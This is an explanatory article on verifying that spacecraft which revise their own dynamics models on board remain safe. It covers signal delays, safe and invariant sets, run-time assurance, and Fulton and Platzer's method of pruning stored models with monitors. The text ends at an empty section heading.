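# Verifying that spacecraft which update their own models on board remain safe

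## Why a spacecraft may have to revise its own model

A spacecraft's flight software contains models, which are equations or networks trained on data that interpret sensor readings or predict how the vehicle will respond to a command. Engineers normally build and test these models on Earth before sending them to the spacecraft, and change them only after a review. In an on-board update, the spacecraft itself computes and applies a change to a model or to the controller that uses it. Verifying the update means showing that the spacecraft stays safe after the change, possibly before any person has looked at it. This problem draws on control theory, machine learning and the older discipline of checking flight software. It matters most far from Earth, where a correction from the ground can arrive too late.

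### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. For a small probe hovering near an asteroid, the plant includes the probe and the forces acting on it, such as the asteroid's gravity and the pressure of sunlight. Cameras, gyroscopes and other sensors measure the plant imperfectly. The software combines their readings with the model's prediction to produce a state estimate, which is a best guess at the probe's position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn. The controller turns that estimate into a command, such as firing one thruster for 0.4 seconds. The probe moves and the loop repeats, often several times a second.

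In symbols, the model is a function $f$ in

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k; \theta) + w_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the command, $\theta$ the model's adjustable numbers, and $w_k$ everything the model leaves out. Some models are very plain. Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators*, estimate a battery's charge by adding up the surplus or deficit of power at each time step.

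A controller with correct logic can still fail if $\theta$ is wrong. Suppose the probe drifts towards the surface at 0.1 metres per second and its thruster can slow it by 0.001 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, or 5 metres, so a controller that starts braking at 6 metres has a metre to spare. If the thruster has weakened to 60 per cent of its rated force, stopping takes 8.3 metres, and the probe hits the surface at about 5 centimetres per second. Changing the thruster's relative strength in the model from 1 to 0.6 would have made the controller brake earlier.

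A spacecraft's surroundings can be as uncertain as its hardware. Agia and colleagues point out that astronomers often know the orbit, rotation and physical properties of small bodies only roughly, and that their irregular shapes produce weak, uneven gravity. A model of these conditions built before arrival therefore relies partly on guesses.

### How long an answer from Earth takes

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, 299,792 kilometres per second, so the minimum delay is a matter of division.

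| Location of the spacecraft | Distance from Earth | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars at its nearest | 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 22 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Saturn | 1.2 to 1.65 billion km | 67 to 92 minutes | 2.2 to 3.1 hours |

A spacecraft that reports a problem to Earth must wait for the signal to travel both ways before it gets an answer. Engineers also need time to work out what happened, which usually takes far longer than the signal's travel time.

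A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, Mars was about 204 million kilometres away, and a radio signal took 11 minutes to reach Earth. By the time the signal of its entry into the atmosphere arrived, the rover had been on the surface for about four minutes. The delay can be a bigger problem during a close approach to a small target. NASA's DART probe struck the asteroid Dimorphos, which was about 160 metres wide, at about 6 kilometres per second in 2022. DART was only 11 million kilometres from Earth, but it travelled more than 400 kilometres in the little over a minute that a signal needed for the round trip.

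The time available to deal with a thruster failure depends on what the spacecraft is doing. A weak thruster in mid-cruise can be left for weeks, but a thruster stuck open needs a much faster response. If it exerts a torque of 1 newton-metre on a probe with a moment of inertia of 1,000 kilogram-square-metres (illustrative figures), the probe's spin increases by 0.001 radians per second every second. After one minute, the probe turns at 3.4 degrees per second. After 45 minutes, the time a radio signal takes to reach Earth and return when Mars is far away, it would make a full turn about every 2.3 seconds and could probably not keep an antenna pointed at Earth to receive commands for fixing the problem.

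None of this proves that the spacecraft must change its model. Software can close a stuck valve by following a rule that engineers wrote before launch, and most autonomy used in deep space so far has been prepared this way. Agia and colleagues list the navigation system that Deep Space 1 used in 1999, the Deep Impact comet encounter of 2005, the asteroid descents of Hayabusa 2 and OSIRIS-REx, DART, and several Mars landings. They say that the standard practice behind such missions is for experts on the ground to carefully craft the models and constraints and send them to the spacecraft. The problem is harder after the valve closes, because the probe has one fewer thruster, and a controller whose model still includes that thruster will command forces the probe can't produce.

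### Reasons for not waiting besides distance

A spacecraft can be out of contact with Earth. This happens when a probe passes behind a planet, or when the Sun comes between Mars and Earth, which disturbs radio links for about two weeks roughly every two years. A relay satellite can help when a planet blocks the signal, and also when the Sun interferes, if the satellite is far enough from the line between Mars and Earth.

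Limited bandwidth can be another reason to compute an update on board, even when the update isn't urgent. Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Orbit*, trained an image-reading network on board a small satellite in low Earth orbit. The training labels sent up to the satellite took 172 kilobytes, while the finished network would have taken 6.5 megabytes. Over a slow deep-space link of 1 kilobit per second, the labels would take 23 minutes to send and the network more than 14 hours.

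Some opportunities, such as a flyby or a braking burn into orbit, are short and happen only once. Ground antennas are also busy. NASA gives congested communication networks as one reason for AstroNav, a system for updating navigation on board. It plans to test AstroNav on the CAPSTONE 02 mission to lunar orbit in late 2027.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. More antennas or a longer contact period would ease congestion, and a spacecraft with nothing nearby to hit can usually point its solar panels at the Sun and wait for instructions. An unreviewed update is hardest to avoid when waiting is dangerous: during a descent, close to an asteroid, or after a failure that quickly gets worse. The case for skipping the review is much weaker when the only gain is a smaller operations team.

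### What an update can change

The smallest change is to a single physical parameter, such as the thruster strength in the braking example. People can read the new value and check whether it is physically possible, but it can still be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Accelerations from one thruster reveal only the ratio of its force to the probe's mass, so they can't distinguish a weak thruster from a heavy probe. If the update changes the thruster strength when the mass was wrong, the model will mispredict the effect of every other thruster, even though its predictions for that one are correct.

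Estimates also degrade when a fault is outside what the designers anticipated. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, simulated a controller that infers hidden actuator faults during flight. When faults were within the range used in training, it recovered from 97.8 per cent of those that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4 per cent of those that changed its strength. An ordinary controller with no knowledge of the fault recovered from none. A retrained version had a success rate of 57 to 67 per cent on faults beyond the training range, and it did worse when given four times as much data from within that range.

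The next step up is to adjust the last layer of a neural network. The earlier layers turn the input $x$ into a list of features $\varphi(x)$, and the last layer combines them with a matrix of weights $W$ into the prediction $W\varphi(x)$. If the spacecraft keeps $\varphi$ fixed and adjusts only $W$, fitting new data becomes a least-squares problem, which a modest computer can solve quickly. But if training never included anything like the new fault, the fixed features may be unable to describe it, whatever the choice of $W$. And if the recent data come only from gentle turns about one axis, they leave some weights almost undetermined, so the prediction for the first sharp turn about another axis may have no data to support it.

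Retraining a whole network removes the limit that fixed features impose, but it also removes most of the ways to inspect the model. The network that Lupu and colleagues flew has about 1.55 million weights. They trained it on 40 thermal images of the Moon, using 30 of them for the fitting itself, in about 13 minutes of computing. Such training can improve a network on the new images but make it worse on cases that no longer appear in the data, and an average score may not reveal the loss. Stored weights can also be corrupted. Gialich, who heads an asteroid-mining company, explains in *Flight Software at AstroForge* that cosmic rays can flip bits in a spacecraft's memory. A range check may catch a flipped bit that gives a thruster an absurd strength, but it is not obvious what value would be absurd for one of a million weights.

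The largest change is to the form of the equations, such as by adding a term for propellant sloshing in a tank or gas escaping from a comet. New terms can bring new state variables, and an earlier safety proof may not include the ones that now matter. Agia and colleagues warn that a more detailed model may depend on states that the spacecraft cannot observe, may need more computing power than it has, and may be more precise than the task requires. Several different equations can also fit the same past data but give different predictions for a later descent.

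This order ranks updates by how hard they are to check, which is not quite the same as how much harm they can do. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers on controllers that learn by trial and reward, and sorts them partly by which decisions the learned component controls. Some networks command torque or thrust directly. Others only give a conventional optimiser its starting guess, so a bad network may waste computing time, but the optimiser still enforces the limits. A single wrong parameter in a controller that fires thrusters can be more dangerous than a large faulty network whose output is only advisory.

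The review also covers networks that fall between fixed and updated ones. Their weights can stay constant while the network keeps a running summary of recent observations and acts on it. This summary serves the same purpose as an updated parameter, though it may be impossible to say which physical quantity it represents.

### Who computes the update, and what checking it involves

Engineers who compute an update on Earth have large simulators, colleagues who can object, and usually time. The spacecraft has fresher data but lacks most of these advantages. Many real arrangements divide the work between the ground and the spacecraft. For the Moon images, people drew the labels on the ground and the satellite computed the weights. Sedaro, a simulation software company, generated a simulator on its ground platform, sent it up and ran it on board a NOVI Space satellite. In such cases, it is useful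 to identify which part takes effect before anyone on Earth has seen it.

Spacecraft need a way to undo even the updates sent from Earth. The flight computer on Lupu and colleagues' satellite keeps a read-only copy of its basic software, applies patches only to a second copy, and returns to the first if the second fails.

Engineers use verification to check whether the system meets its stated requirements, and validation to check whether those requirements, and the model behind them, are right for the real mission. A proof that the hovering probe never comes within 10 metres of the asteroid verifies the controller against a model. If that model overstates the thruster's force, the probe may still crash even though the proof is correct.

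Lupu and colleagues found in a ground test that training a network could overload a power supply that had passed an earlier test. In the earlier test, they ran continuous matrix multiplication on the graphics processor, which draws more power on average than training does. When they ran the actual training on an engineering copy of the hardware, the computer lost power after about 30 seconds. Training draws very short spikes of current, and these exceeded what the supply could deliver. The earlier test was valid for average power but did not check for such spikes. They fixed the problem by lowering the computer's power setting from 20 to 15 watts.

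A model updated on board must be verified and validated again. The spacecraft can in principle verify the new model by calculation, against requirements that engineers stored beforehand. Validation needs evidence from the plant itself, and after a failure that evidence may be only a few minutes of odd sensor readings.

### Learned control in orbit in late 2026

Learned controllers have flown, but mostly with weights fixed before use. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a neural network that controlled the orientation of InnoCube, a small German satellite, after training entirely in simulation. Lu and colleagues report that it succeeded in all seven of its trials in orbit, while the satellite's standard controller succeeded in three of seven. These trials are real evidence of performance but weak evidence of safety, because seven successes in seven trials are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with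 a failure rate as high as about one in three. Most of the evidence in the 203 papers comes from simulation.

Advanced Space, which operates NASA's CAPSTONE spacecraft at the Moon, had a neural network design a manoeuvre on board and then ran the result through a separate on-board safety check. The first attempt ended in a software failure, which exercised the error handling. In another CAPSTONE experiment, Advanced Space (2024) used a network to detect navigation problems such as small unexpected accelerations, which can indicate that a model no longer fits.

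Training in orbit is rarer but no longer new. Lupu and colleagues credit the European satellite OPS-SAT, launched in 2019, with the first retraining of an on-board model on live flight data. They also list ION SCV004, a D-Orbit satellite launched in 2022, which trained a cloud-detection model on board. Their own experiment went further by using the retrained network to steer the satellite. The network found the Moon in each image, and the attitude controller turned the satellite to centre the Moon.

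The network scored above 0.9 in the August 2025 training, on a measure of overlap with the labels where 1 is perfect, but the early tracking runs were poor. On 9 January 2026 the commanded point lay on average 580 pixels from the centre of the image. On 26 January the average was 7 pixels, with the same weights, which came from a second training session in December. Between those runs, the team had doubled the camera's frame rate and reduced a control gain mistakenly set to 2, which had turned a 10-pixel offset of the Moon into a 20-pixel command. The gain and the lag in the control loop had made the satellite swing past its target. An accurate model was not enough for good tracking, and people on the ground had to find the cause between runs. A distant spacecraft applying its own update would not have their help, so later proposals surround the updated part with monitors and a simpler fallback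 controller.

Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that AstroForge plans to fly Autonomy-1 "without a single command from the ground" after it separates from its rocket. According to the company's announcement, quoted at more length in Футуро's Ukrainian version of the article, *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах у 2027 році запустить першу у*, the decision-making system, Solo, runs on top of conventional flight software built on physical models. On an earlier asteroid mission, DeepSpace-2, Solo is to work in shadow mode, making decisions that the spacecraft does not carry out. Gialich, in *We Built the Spacecraft*, gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the planned launch date for that mission.

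Autonomy-1 will orbit the Earth, so neither distance nor signal delay requires it to fly without commands. AstroForge wants to run many probes at once and considers it too difficult and expensive to command them by hand. The company also lost its Odin probe in deep space in 2025 after communication problems. However, a spacecraft does not need a changing model to fly without commands. It can make every decision using equations that engineers approved before launch, which is how AstroForge describes Solo's foundations.

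## Stating what must remain safe after an update

To be testable, a claim that an update is safe must state what must never happen, from which starting states, for how long, and under what assumptions about the thrusters and sensors. For a probe near an asteroid, the claim might be that the probe will not come within 10 metres of the surface in the hour after it adopts the new model, provided that it is more than 25 metres from the surface and closing at no more than 0.5 metres per second when it adopts the model, and that its thruster delivers at least 60 per cent of its rated force. An engineer can search for a counterexample in a simulator or try to prove that there is none.

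### From a sentence to a formula

Spacecraft requirements usually start as ordinary sentences. For *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) collected 116 requirements from published work and translated them with FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at each moment. Many of the sentences were ambiguous. They often left out timing, so the researchers had to infer it from what they knew of the mission. For instance, Int-Ball2, a camera robot on the International Space Station, must return to its dock when its battery is low. The formal version needs a number for "low" and a deadline for reacting, which the researchers set at the next time step.

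Errors can also arise when a safety requirement is translated into a formula. The SPHERES satellites, which flew inside the International Space Station, had to stay within a two-metre cube formed by their navigation beacons. Etumi and colleagues write this as x<2, y<2 and z<2 whenever a satellite is moving. The formula has no lower limits, so a satellite 50 metres away in the negative direction would satisfy it. A program checking updates on board would apply the formula as written, without the lower limits that a human reader who knows about the cube would supply.

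This section concerns safety properties, which hold if something bad never happens. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues contrast them with liveness properties, which hold if something good eventually happens, in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025). For example, "the probe never comes within 10 metres of the surface" is a safety property, while "the probe eventually photographs the crater" is a liveness property. A safe update can still be useless if it lets the probe drift off into empty space without photographing the crater.

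Mathematically, each safety property is a function $\varphi_i(x)$ of the state that is zero or positive when the property holds. For the 10-metre rule, $\varphi(x) = d - 10$, where $d$ is the distance to the surface in metres.

### Why one safe next step is not enough

Suppose a spacecraft is 3 metres from an obstacle, closing at 0.5 metres per second, and can brake at 0.02 metres per second squared. Even if it brakes fully and immediately, it will hit the obstacle about seven seconds later at 0.36 metres per second. A check that looks only one second ahead would miss this, because the craft will still be about 2.5 metres away then, whatever it does.

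Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, therefore distinguish two sets of states. The allowable set contains every state that meets all the conditions at this moment:

$$C_A = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The safe set $S$ is a part of $C_A$ that is also invariant, meaning that a state which starts inside it stays inside:

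$$x_0 \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x_k \in S \text{ for all } k \ge 0.$$

Whether a set $S$ is invariant depends on the controller. If the designers have not chosen a controller yet, they can require $S$ to be control invariant, meaning that from every state in $S$, at least one command within the actuators' limits keeps the next state in $S$.

For a craft approaching head-on at speed $v$ with maximum braking $a$, the safe states are those with distance $d \ge v^2/2a$. At 0.5 metres per second, with maximum braking of 0.02 m/s², this distance is 6.25 metres. Between 0 and 6.25 metres, the craft is in the allowable set but outside the safe set, because it can no longer avoid a collision.

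Checking one step ahead works if we test whether the next state lies in $S$ rather than in $C_A$. By the definition of control invariance, a suitable command will then exist at every later step.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, compared planners on simulated ground robots. A planner that looked half a second ahead and required only that the predicted positions be clear of obstacles succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. A second planner also required the last predicted state to lie inside a learned estimate of the safe set. At this short horizon, its success rate was up to 52 percentage points higher than that of the best planner without that condition. Because the learned set was only approximate, the method improved performance but did not guarantee safety.

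### A more accurate model can be less safe

Now suppose the thruster has weakened and the craft updates its model. At full thrust, the craft braked at 0.02 metres per second squared. To stop from 0.5 metres per second, it needs 7.81 metres at 80 per cent thrust and 10.42 metres at 60 per cent. If the updated model estimates 80 per cent thrust but the actual thrust is 60 per cent, the craft starts braking 2.6 metres too late.

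| Thrust in the model | Braking starts at | Result if the true thrust is 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 6.25 m | Hits at 0.32 m/s |
| 80 per cent | 7.81 m | Hits at 0.25 m/s |
| 62 per cent | 10.08 m | Hits at 0.09 m/s |
| 60 per cent | 10.42 m | Stops exactly at the obstacle |
| 50 per cent | 12.50 m | Stops 2.08 m short |

When the estimate $\hat\theta$ is higher than the true thrust $\theta$, the impact speed is $v\sqrt{1 - \theta/\hat\theta}$. The update from 100 to 80 per cent halves the error, but the craft still crashes. An estimate of 62 per cent is off by only 2 percentage points and also leads to a collision, while an estimate of 50 per cent is off by 10 and the craft stops in time. Safety depends on the direction of the error. An average prediction error treats both directions alike, so it can rank a model that leads to a crash above one that doesn't.

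A more accurate model still helps in most cases. *V-OCBF* (2025) reports that in a simulated ground-vehicle test, 99.52 per cent of episodes were safe when the safety software used the exact equations of motion, 98.28 per cent with a learned model, and 96.32 per cent with a model trained for a quarter as long. But good average accuracy is weak evidence about a particular decision. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, notes that a planner can choose the wrong action even when the usual prediction measures look acceptable.

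One response is to train the model to be most accurate where mistakes are dangerous. Derajić gave extra weight to errors near the edge of the safe set, and the share of states wrongly classified as safe fell from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent. The weighting applies equally to errors in both directions, so it cannot guarantee that the predicted safe set lies inside the true one. According to *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), extra weight on the safety-critical parts of the state may also increase the overall prediction error.

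An update also moves the boundary of the safe set. A craft 9 metres away and closing at 0.5 metres per second is inside the safe set for 80 per cent thrust but outside the one for 60 per cent. If the craft learns only then that its thrust is 60 per cent, it can no longer stop in time. The requirement therefore has to hold before the update, for the weakest thruster the engineers consider possible: $d \ge v^2/(2a\theta_{\min})$. This takes extra time and fuel when the thruster is healthy, because the craft always approaches as if the thruster were weak.

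### What the requirements look like for a spacecraft

Hobbs and colleagues list eleven requirements, originally drawn from a hazard analysis, for one spacecraft working close to another. Numerical values for these requirements come from two simulation studies of a small satellite inspecting another spacecraft. The motion and fuel limits below are from Dunlap and colleagues, and the rest are from McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*.

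| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Separation | At least 10 m between the centres of the two craft |
| Speed | At most 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s per metre of distance, and never above 1 m/s along any axis |
| Drift after a loss of thrust | No collision for 500 seconds |
| Range | At most 1,000 m from the other craft |
| Fuel | Total velocity change of at most 20 m/s |
| Sensor | At least 40 degrees away from the Sun |
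| Antenna | Within 90 degrees of the direction to Earth |
| Temperature | At most 10 °C on one monitored side |
| Battery | At least 1 kilojoule |
| Rotation | At most 1 degree per second about each axis |

Most of these limits describe the allowable set, and engineers have to work out the safe set from them. For separation, Dunlap and colleagues start with a 1-newton thruster on a 12-kilogram craft, which gives 0.083 metres per second every second. They subtract the strongest pull that orbital motion could exert against the braking, which leaves 0.078. The safe set then requires

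$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.078 \times (r - 10)} \ge v,$$

where $r$ is the distance between the two centres in metres and $v$ the closing speed in metres per second. This is the stopping formula again, with a margin for orbital motion. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, later enforced the same condition on drones that flew scaled-down spacecraft trajectories.

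The number 0.078 is a model parameter. If the thruster weakens to 60 per cent, the available braking falls to about 0.045, and software that still uses 0.078 will intervene too late. The speed limit won't prevent the resulting collision, but it will limit the damage, because it allows only 0.22 metres per second at 10 metres. The speed limit is also much less sensitive to a weak thruster. The inequality that Dunlap and colleagues use to check it implies that the craft could still obey the limit with about a tenth of its rated force, provided the software accounted for the loss.

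The battery needs a reserve, similar to a stopping distance, to last until the craft can turn its solar panel toward the Sun. McQuinn and colleagues assume that the craft uses 15 watts and that the panel generates power only when it points within 90 degrees of the Sun. If the panel faces directly away, the craft must turn 90 degrees before it gets any power, which takes at least 90 seconds at the maximum rate and uses 1.35 kilojoules. It must therefore start with at least 2.35 kilojoules to stay above the 1-kilojoule minimum. Their software raises the required charge as the panel turns away from the Sun.

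### When two requirements conflict

A craft may be able to meet each of two requirements separately but not both together. Suppose the shortest turn back towards the Sun would sweep the sensor across it. The craft must then take a longer route, and if this adds 20 seconds, it uses another 300 joules. A reserve of 2.35 kilojoules was enough for the battery rule alone but is too small to meet both the battery and sensor rules. In general, two sets can each be control invariant while their overlap is not, because the command that keeps the state in one set may push it out of the other.

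McQuinn and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations, each starting from a random state that met all the requirements. Excluding the antenna requirement, the spacecraft met every requirement in 98.32 per cent of them. Of the 84 failures, 43 violated the sensor requirement and 32 the battery requirement, and many violated more than one. The simulations used exact measurements and had no disturbances, so noise cannot explain the failures.

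They left out the antenna rule because they had allowed the software to break it. They added a slack variable to the rule, a number that measures how far the craft misses the requirement, with a penalty so large that the software breaks the rule only when it finds no other solution. In one run the craft broke the antenna rule after about 1,100 seconds, probably to stay within its rotation limit. When they moved the slack variable to the sensor rule and repeated the run, the craft kept its antenna within the limit but pointed the sensor too close to the Sun.

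When safety requirements conflict, someone has to decide which matter most. Hobbs and colleagues built a prototype screen on which an operator ranks the requirements by dragging tiles. A distant spacecraft needs this ranking on board before the update, along with a rule for what to do if no command satisfies even the top requirements. An update can also reveal new conflicts. For example, if a reaction wheel has weakened and the craft turns more slowly, the time it needs to recharge may no longer be compatible with the other requirements.

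A fuel limit conflicts with nearly every other safety rule. A strict limit could forbid the burn that avoids a collision, so Dunlap and colleagues keep it out of the safe set. Instead, before the spacecraft reaches the limit, a backup controller moves it onto an elliptical path around the other spacecraft, where it needs no more fuel. On this path it stays a safe distance from the other spacecraft, but it may break some of the other rules.

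### Three forms of guarantee

Once engineers have stated the property, they can support it in three ways.

A proof covers every model in an admissible set $\Theta$ and every disturbance in a bounded set $W$:

$$\text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,\; x_0 \in S \text{ and } w_k \in W:\quad x_k \in S \text{ for all } k \ge 0.$$

The proof already applies to any update that stays within $\Theta$. *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission* (Chan and Mitra, 2017) uses formal verification tools to check one spacecraft's approach to another for ranges of starting states. It also checks the case where the approaching craft loses propulsion and coasts.

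A statistical bound allows some failures. It has the form "with confidence $1-\delta$, the probability of breaking the rule during the manoeuvre is at most $\varepsilon$". Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest failure rate the bound allows, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound is wrong because the tests happened to show too few failures. *An Offline-Sampling SMPC Framework with Application to Automated Space Maneuvers* (2018) describes rendezvous rules of this kind, with a maximum permitted probability of violation. The period also has to be explicit, because risk accumulates over time. If the minutes are independent, a risk of 0.1 per cent per minute gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure over 1,000 minutes.

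*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser safety constraint, common in reinforcement learning, that limits only the expected total of violations. This suits wheel wear better than collisions, because a craft cannot make up for a crash later.

The third form is a run-time promise that a monitor will step in while a fallback controller can still keep the craft safe, whatever the updated controller commands. It places almost no limits on the update itself, which may be very bad. Hobbs and colleagues give a simple example, the "safe mode" of ordinary spacecraft, in which the craft charges from its solar panels and tries to regain contact after a fault.

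All three depend on assumptions about the hardware and surroundings.

A proof that assumes the thruster delivers between 60 and 100 per cent thrust does not cover 55 per cent, at which the craft in the stopping example needs 11.36 metres to stop. A statistical bound requires tests that include the faults the craft will have. A monitor does not remove the problem, because the fallback controller usually brakes with the same thruster.

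**Sensing.** If the distance reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres and the speed reading by up to 0.02 metres per second, the craft must begin braking at a measured 11.77 metres instead of 10.42 at 60 per cent thrust. A proof needs limits on these errors, a statistical test needs realistic errors, and a monitor needs measurements that can show when the model is wrong. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), a simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. The error between predictions and observations rose sharply, but a score based on the consistency of the software's own predictions stayed low.

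**Computing time.** A proof depends on each command arriving on schedule, and statistical tests have to finish before the craft needs the update. For a monitor, any delay adds to the stopping distance. Hobbs and colleagues report that most of their run-time checks took well under 2 milliseconds on processors suitable for space. A craft moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 1 millimetre in 2 milliseconds. Checking ten times a second adds up to 5 centimetres, and waiting 10 seconds for a slow calculation would add 5 metres.

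**Disturbances.** A proof requires a firm limit on forces such as gas escaping from a comet, and a monitor requires a limit on how far those forces can push the craft between checks. Since $w$ includes the model's own errors, a better model can justify a smaller $W$ and a less cautious controller, but only if someone can bound the remaining error. A statistical bound assumes that the test conditions resemble those in flight, which is doubtful just after a failure. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* also requires test data that was not used in the learning, so a craft with five minutes of data from a damaged thruster has to divide that data between fitting the new model and testing it.

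Engineers can combine the three forms, but the combined guarantee is only as strong as its weakest part. If measurements show with 99 per cent confidence that the thrust is at least 60 per cent, and a proof covers everything from 60 per cent upwards, the guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence, not with certainty.

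## Proving safety in advance for a set of possible models

Proving a controller safe usually takes more computing and more human help than a spacecraft has available after a fault. Engineers can instead do the proofs before launch. They choose a set of models the spacecraft might need, prove that it can fly safely under each one, and store the results on board. In flight, the spacecraft only has to work out which stored models still fit its measurements. The set can be a short list, such as a thruster at 60, 80 or 100 per cent of its rated force, or a continuous range, such as every value from 60 to 100 per cent.

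### Changing a model and its proof together

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for lists. Each of their models combines equations of motion with a control program that defines the permitted commands, a safety property, and a formal proof that the program enforces it. They write these models in differential dynamic logic, a notation for software that makes decisions at intervals while a physical system moves continuously:

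$$\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}.$$

If the starting state satisfies "init", and the control program and the equations of motion then alternate any number of times, the state always satisfies "safe".

In the stopping example, let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the closing speed, $a$ the braking rate of a healthy thruster (0.02 metres per second squared) and $\theta$ the thruster's relative strength. The property "safe" is $d \ge 0$. The "plant" part contains the equations $d' = -v$ and $v' = -a\theta$ during braking. The "ctrl" part always permits full braking, but permits coasting only if

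$$d - vT \ge \frac{v^2}{2a\theta},$$

where $T$ is the time until the next decision. This means that after coasting for that long, the craft must still have room to stop.

The strength $\theta$ appears in both the equations and the control program. If an update changed it only in the equations, the program would let a craft with a weak thruster coast for too long, and the old proof would no longer apply. Fulton and Platzer therefore define a verification-preserving model update as a procedure that takes a model and a script that proves it safe, and returns a new model and a script that proves the new model safe. The scripts run in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic.

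Fulton and Platzer's simplest update replaces a symbol such as $\theta$ with a measured number throughout the model and the proof. Another adds a disturbance to the equations and widens the controller's margins to match. A third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and makes the controller keep clear of the whole circle. They also describe an update that needs no initial model. It builds equations, a controller and a proof from recorded data, but only for systems whose equations have fairly simple exact solutions. In principle a machine could run any of these updates during operation, but finding new proofs takes a lot of computation, so Fulton and Platzer recommend doing that at design time.

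### Two monitors and a shrinking list

KeYmaera X can turn each proved model into two monitors, which are formulas that a computer can evaluate quickly. The controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed command, and returns "true" only if the model's control program permits that command. The model monitor takes the previous state, the command and the new state, and returns "true" only if the change is possible under the model.

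The learning algorithm uses both at every step:

1. Start with the full list of models.
2. After each command, run every model monitor on what happened, and delete the models that cannot explain it.
3. Find the commands that the controller monitors of all the remaining models permit.
4. Let the learning software choose one of these commands by any method.
5. Carry out the command, record the result and return to step 2.

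Suppose the craft stores three models and is 30 metres from the obstacle. The distances below leave out the few centimetres the craft travels between decisions.

| Thrust in the model | At 0.5 m/s, the craft may coast until | Speed lost in a 2-second test firing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 6.25 m | 0.040 m/s |
| 80 per cent | 7.81 m | 0.032 m/s |
| 60 per cent | 10.42 m | 0.024 m/s |

While all three models are on the list, the craft has to follow the strictest and start braking at 10.42 metres. It can test its thruster early by braking for two seconds, which all three models permit. Suppose it measures a loss of 0.031 metres per second, with an error of up to 0.004. The 100 per cent model is consistent only with readings of 0.036 or more, and the 60 per cent model only with readings of 0.028 or less, so the craft deletes both. At 0.5 metres per second, it can now wait until 7.81 metres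 to start braking.

Deleting the 100 per cent model did not change when the craft must brake, because a model that required earlier braking was still on the list. The craft could brake later only because the model with the weakest thruster was ruled out.

The length of the test depends heavily on the accuracy of the sensors. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.02 metres per second, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.04. To be sure of telling neighbouring models apart, the craft would have to fire for more than 20 seconds. At 80 per cent thrust, that would remove nearly two-thirds of its speed, so the test would take up most of the braking manoeuvre.

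### Why the craft stays safe, and when it might not

Fulton and Platzer prove that if one model on the initial list is accurate, every state the system reaches is safe. They prove it by induction, showing that at every step the current state is safe and the accurate model is still on the list.

By assumption, the system starts in a safe state and the accurate model starts on the list. Suppose both facts are true at some step. Because the accurate model is on the list, its controller monitor has approved the next command. The plant behaves as that model describes, and the stored proof covers an approved command followed by that behaviour, so the next state is safe. The observed behaviour also matches the accurate model, so the model monitor keeps it on the list. Both facts are therefore true at the next step, and by induction at every step while the system runs.

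The spacecraft doesn't need to know which model on the list is accurate. Every command has to be safe under all of them, including the accurate one, so wrong models can make the craft more cautious but not less safe.

A model is "accurate" if it allows for everything the plant does, so a model with a large disturbance term can be accurate without making precise predictions. The theorem does not guarantee safety if every model on the list is inaccurate, and measurements may not reveal this.

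Suppose the true thrust is 70 per cent. The two-second test then slows the craft by 0.028 metres per second, but with measurement error the craft might read 0.030. This reading fits the 80 per cent model and rules out the 60 and 100 per cent models. The craft therefore deletes the 60 per cent model, the only one on its list that would have kept it safe. Although every monitor works as designed, the craft starts braking 7.81 metres from the obstacle when it needs 8.93, and hits it at 0.18 metres per second.

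With a measurement error of at most 0.001, the craft would delete all three models. This is a useful warning, but the published algorithm has no rule for this case. Step 3 searches for commands that every remaining model permits, so when no models remain, every command passes. An on-board version would need an extra rule, such as handing control to a fallback controller when the list is empty.

The accurate model also has to stay accurate. If the thruster weakens to 60 per cent after the craft has deleted the 60 per cent model, the theorem no longer applies.

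Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that prefers commands likely to rule out a model. They prove that the probability that the list shrinks to the accurate model approaches 1 if, in every state, there is a safe command that would rule out each wrong model. Coasting can't rule out a wrong thrust value, so a craft that only coasts will keep all three models.

### The cruise-control experiment

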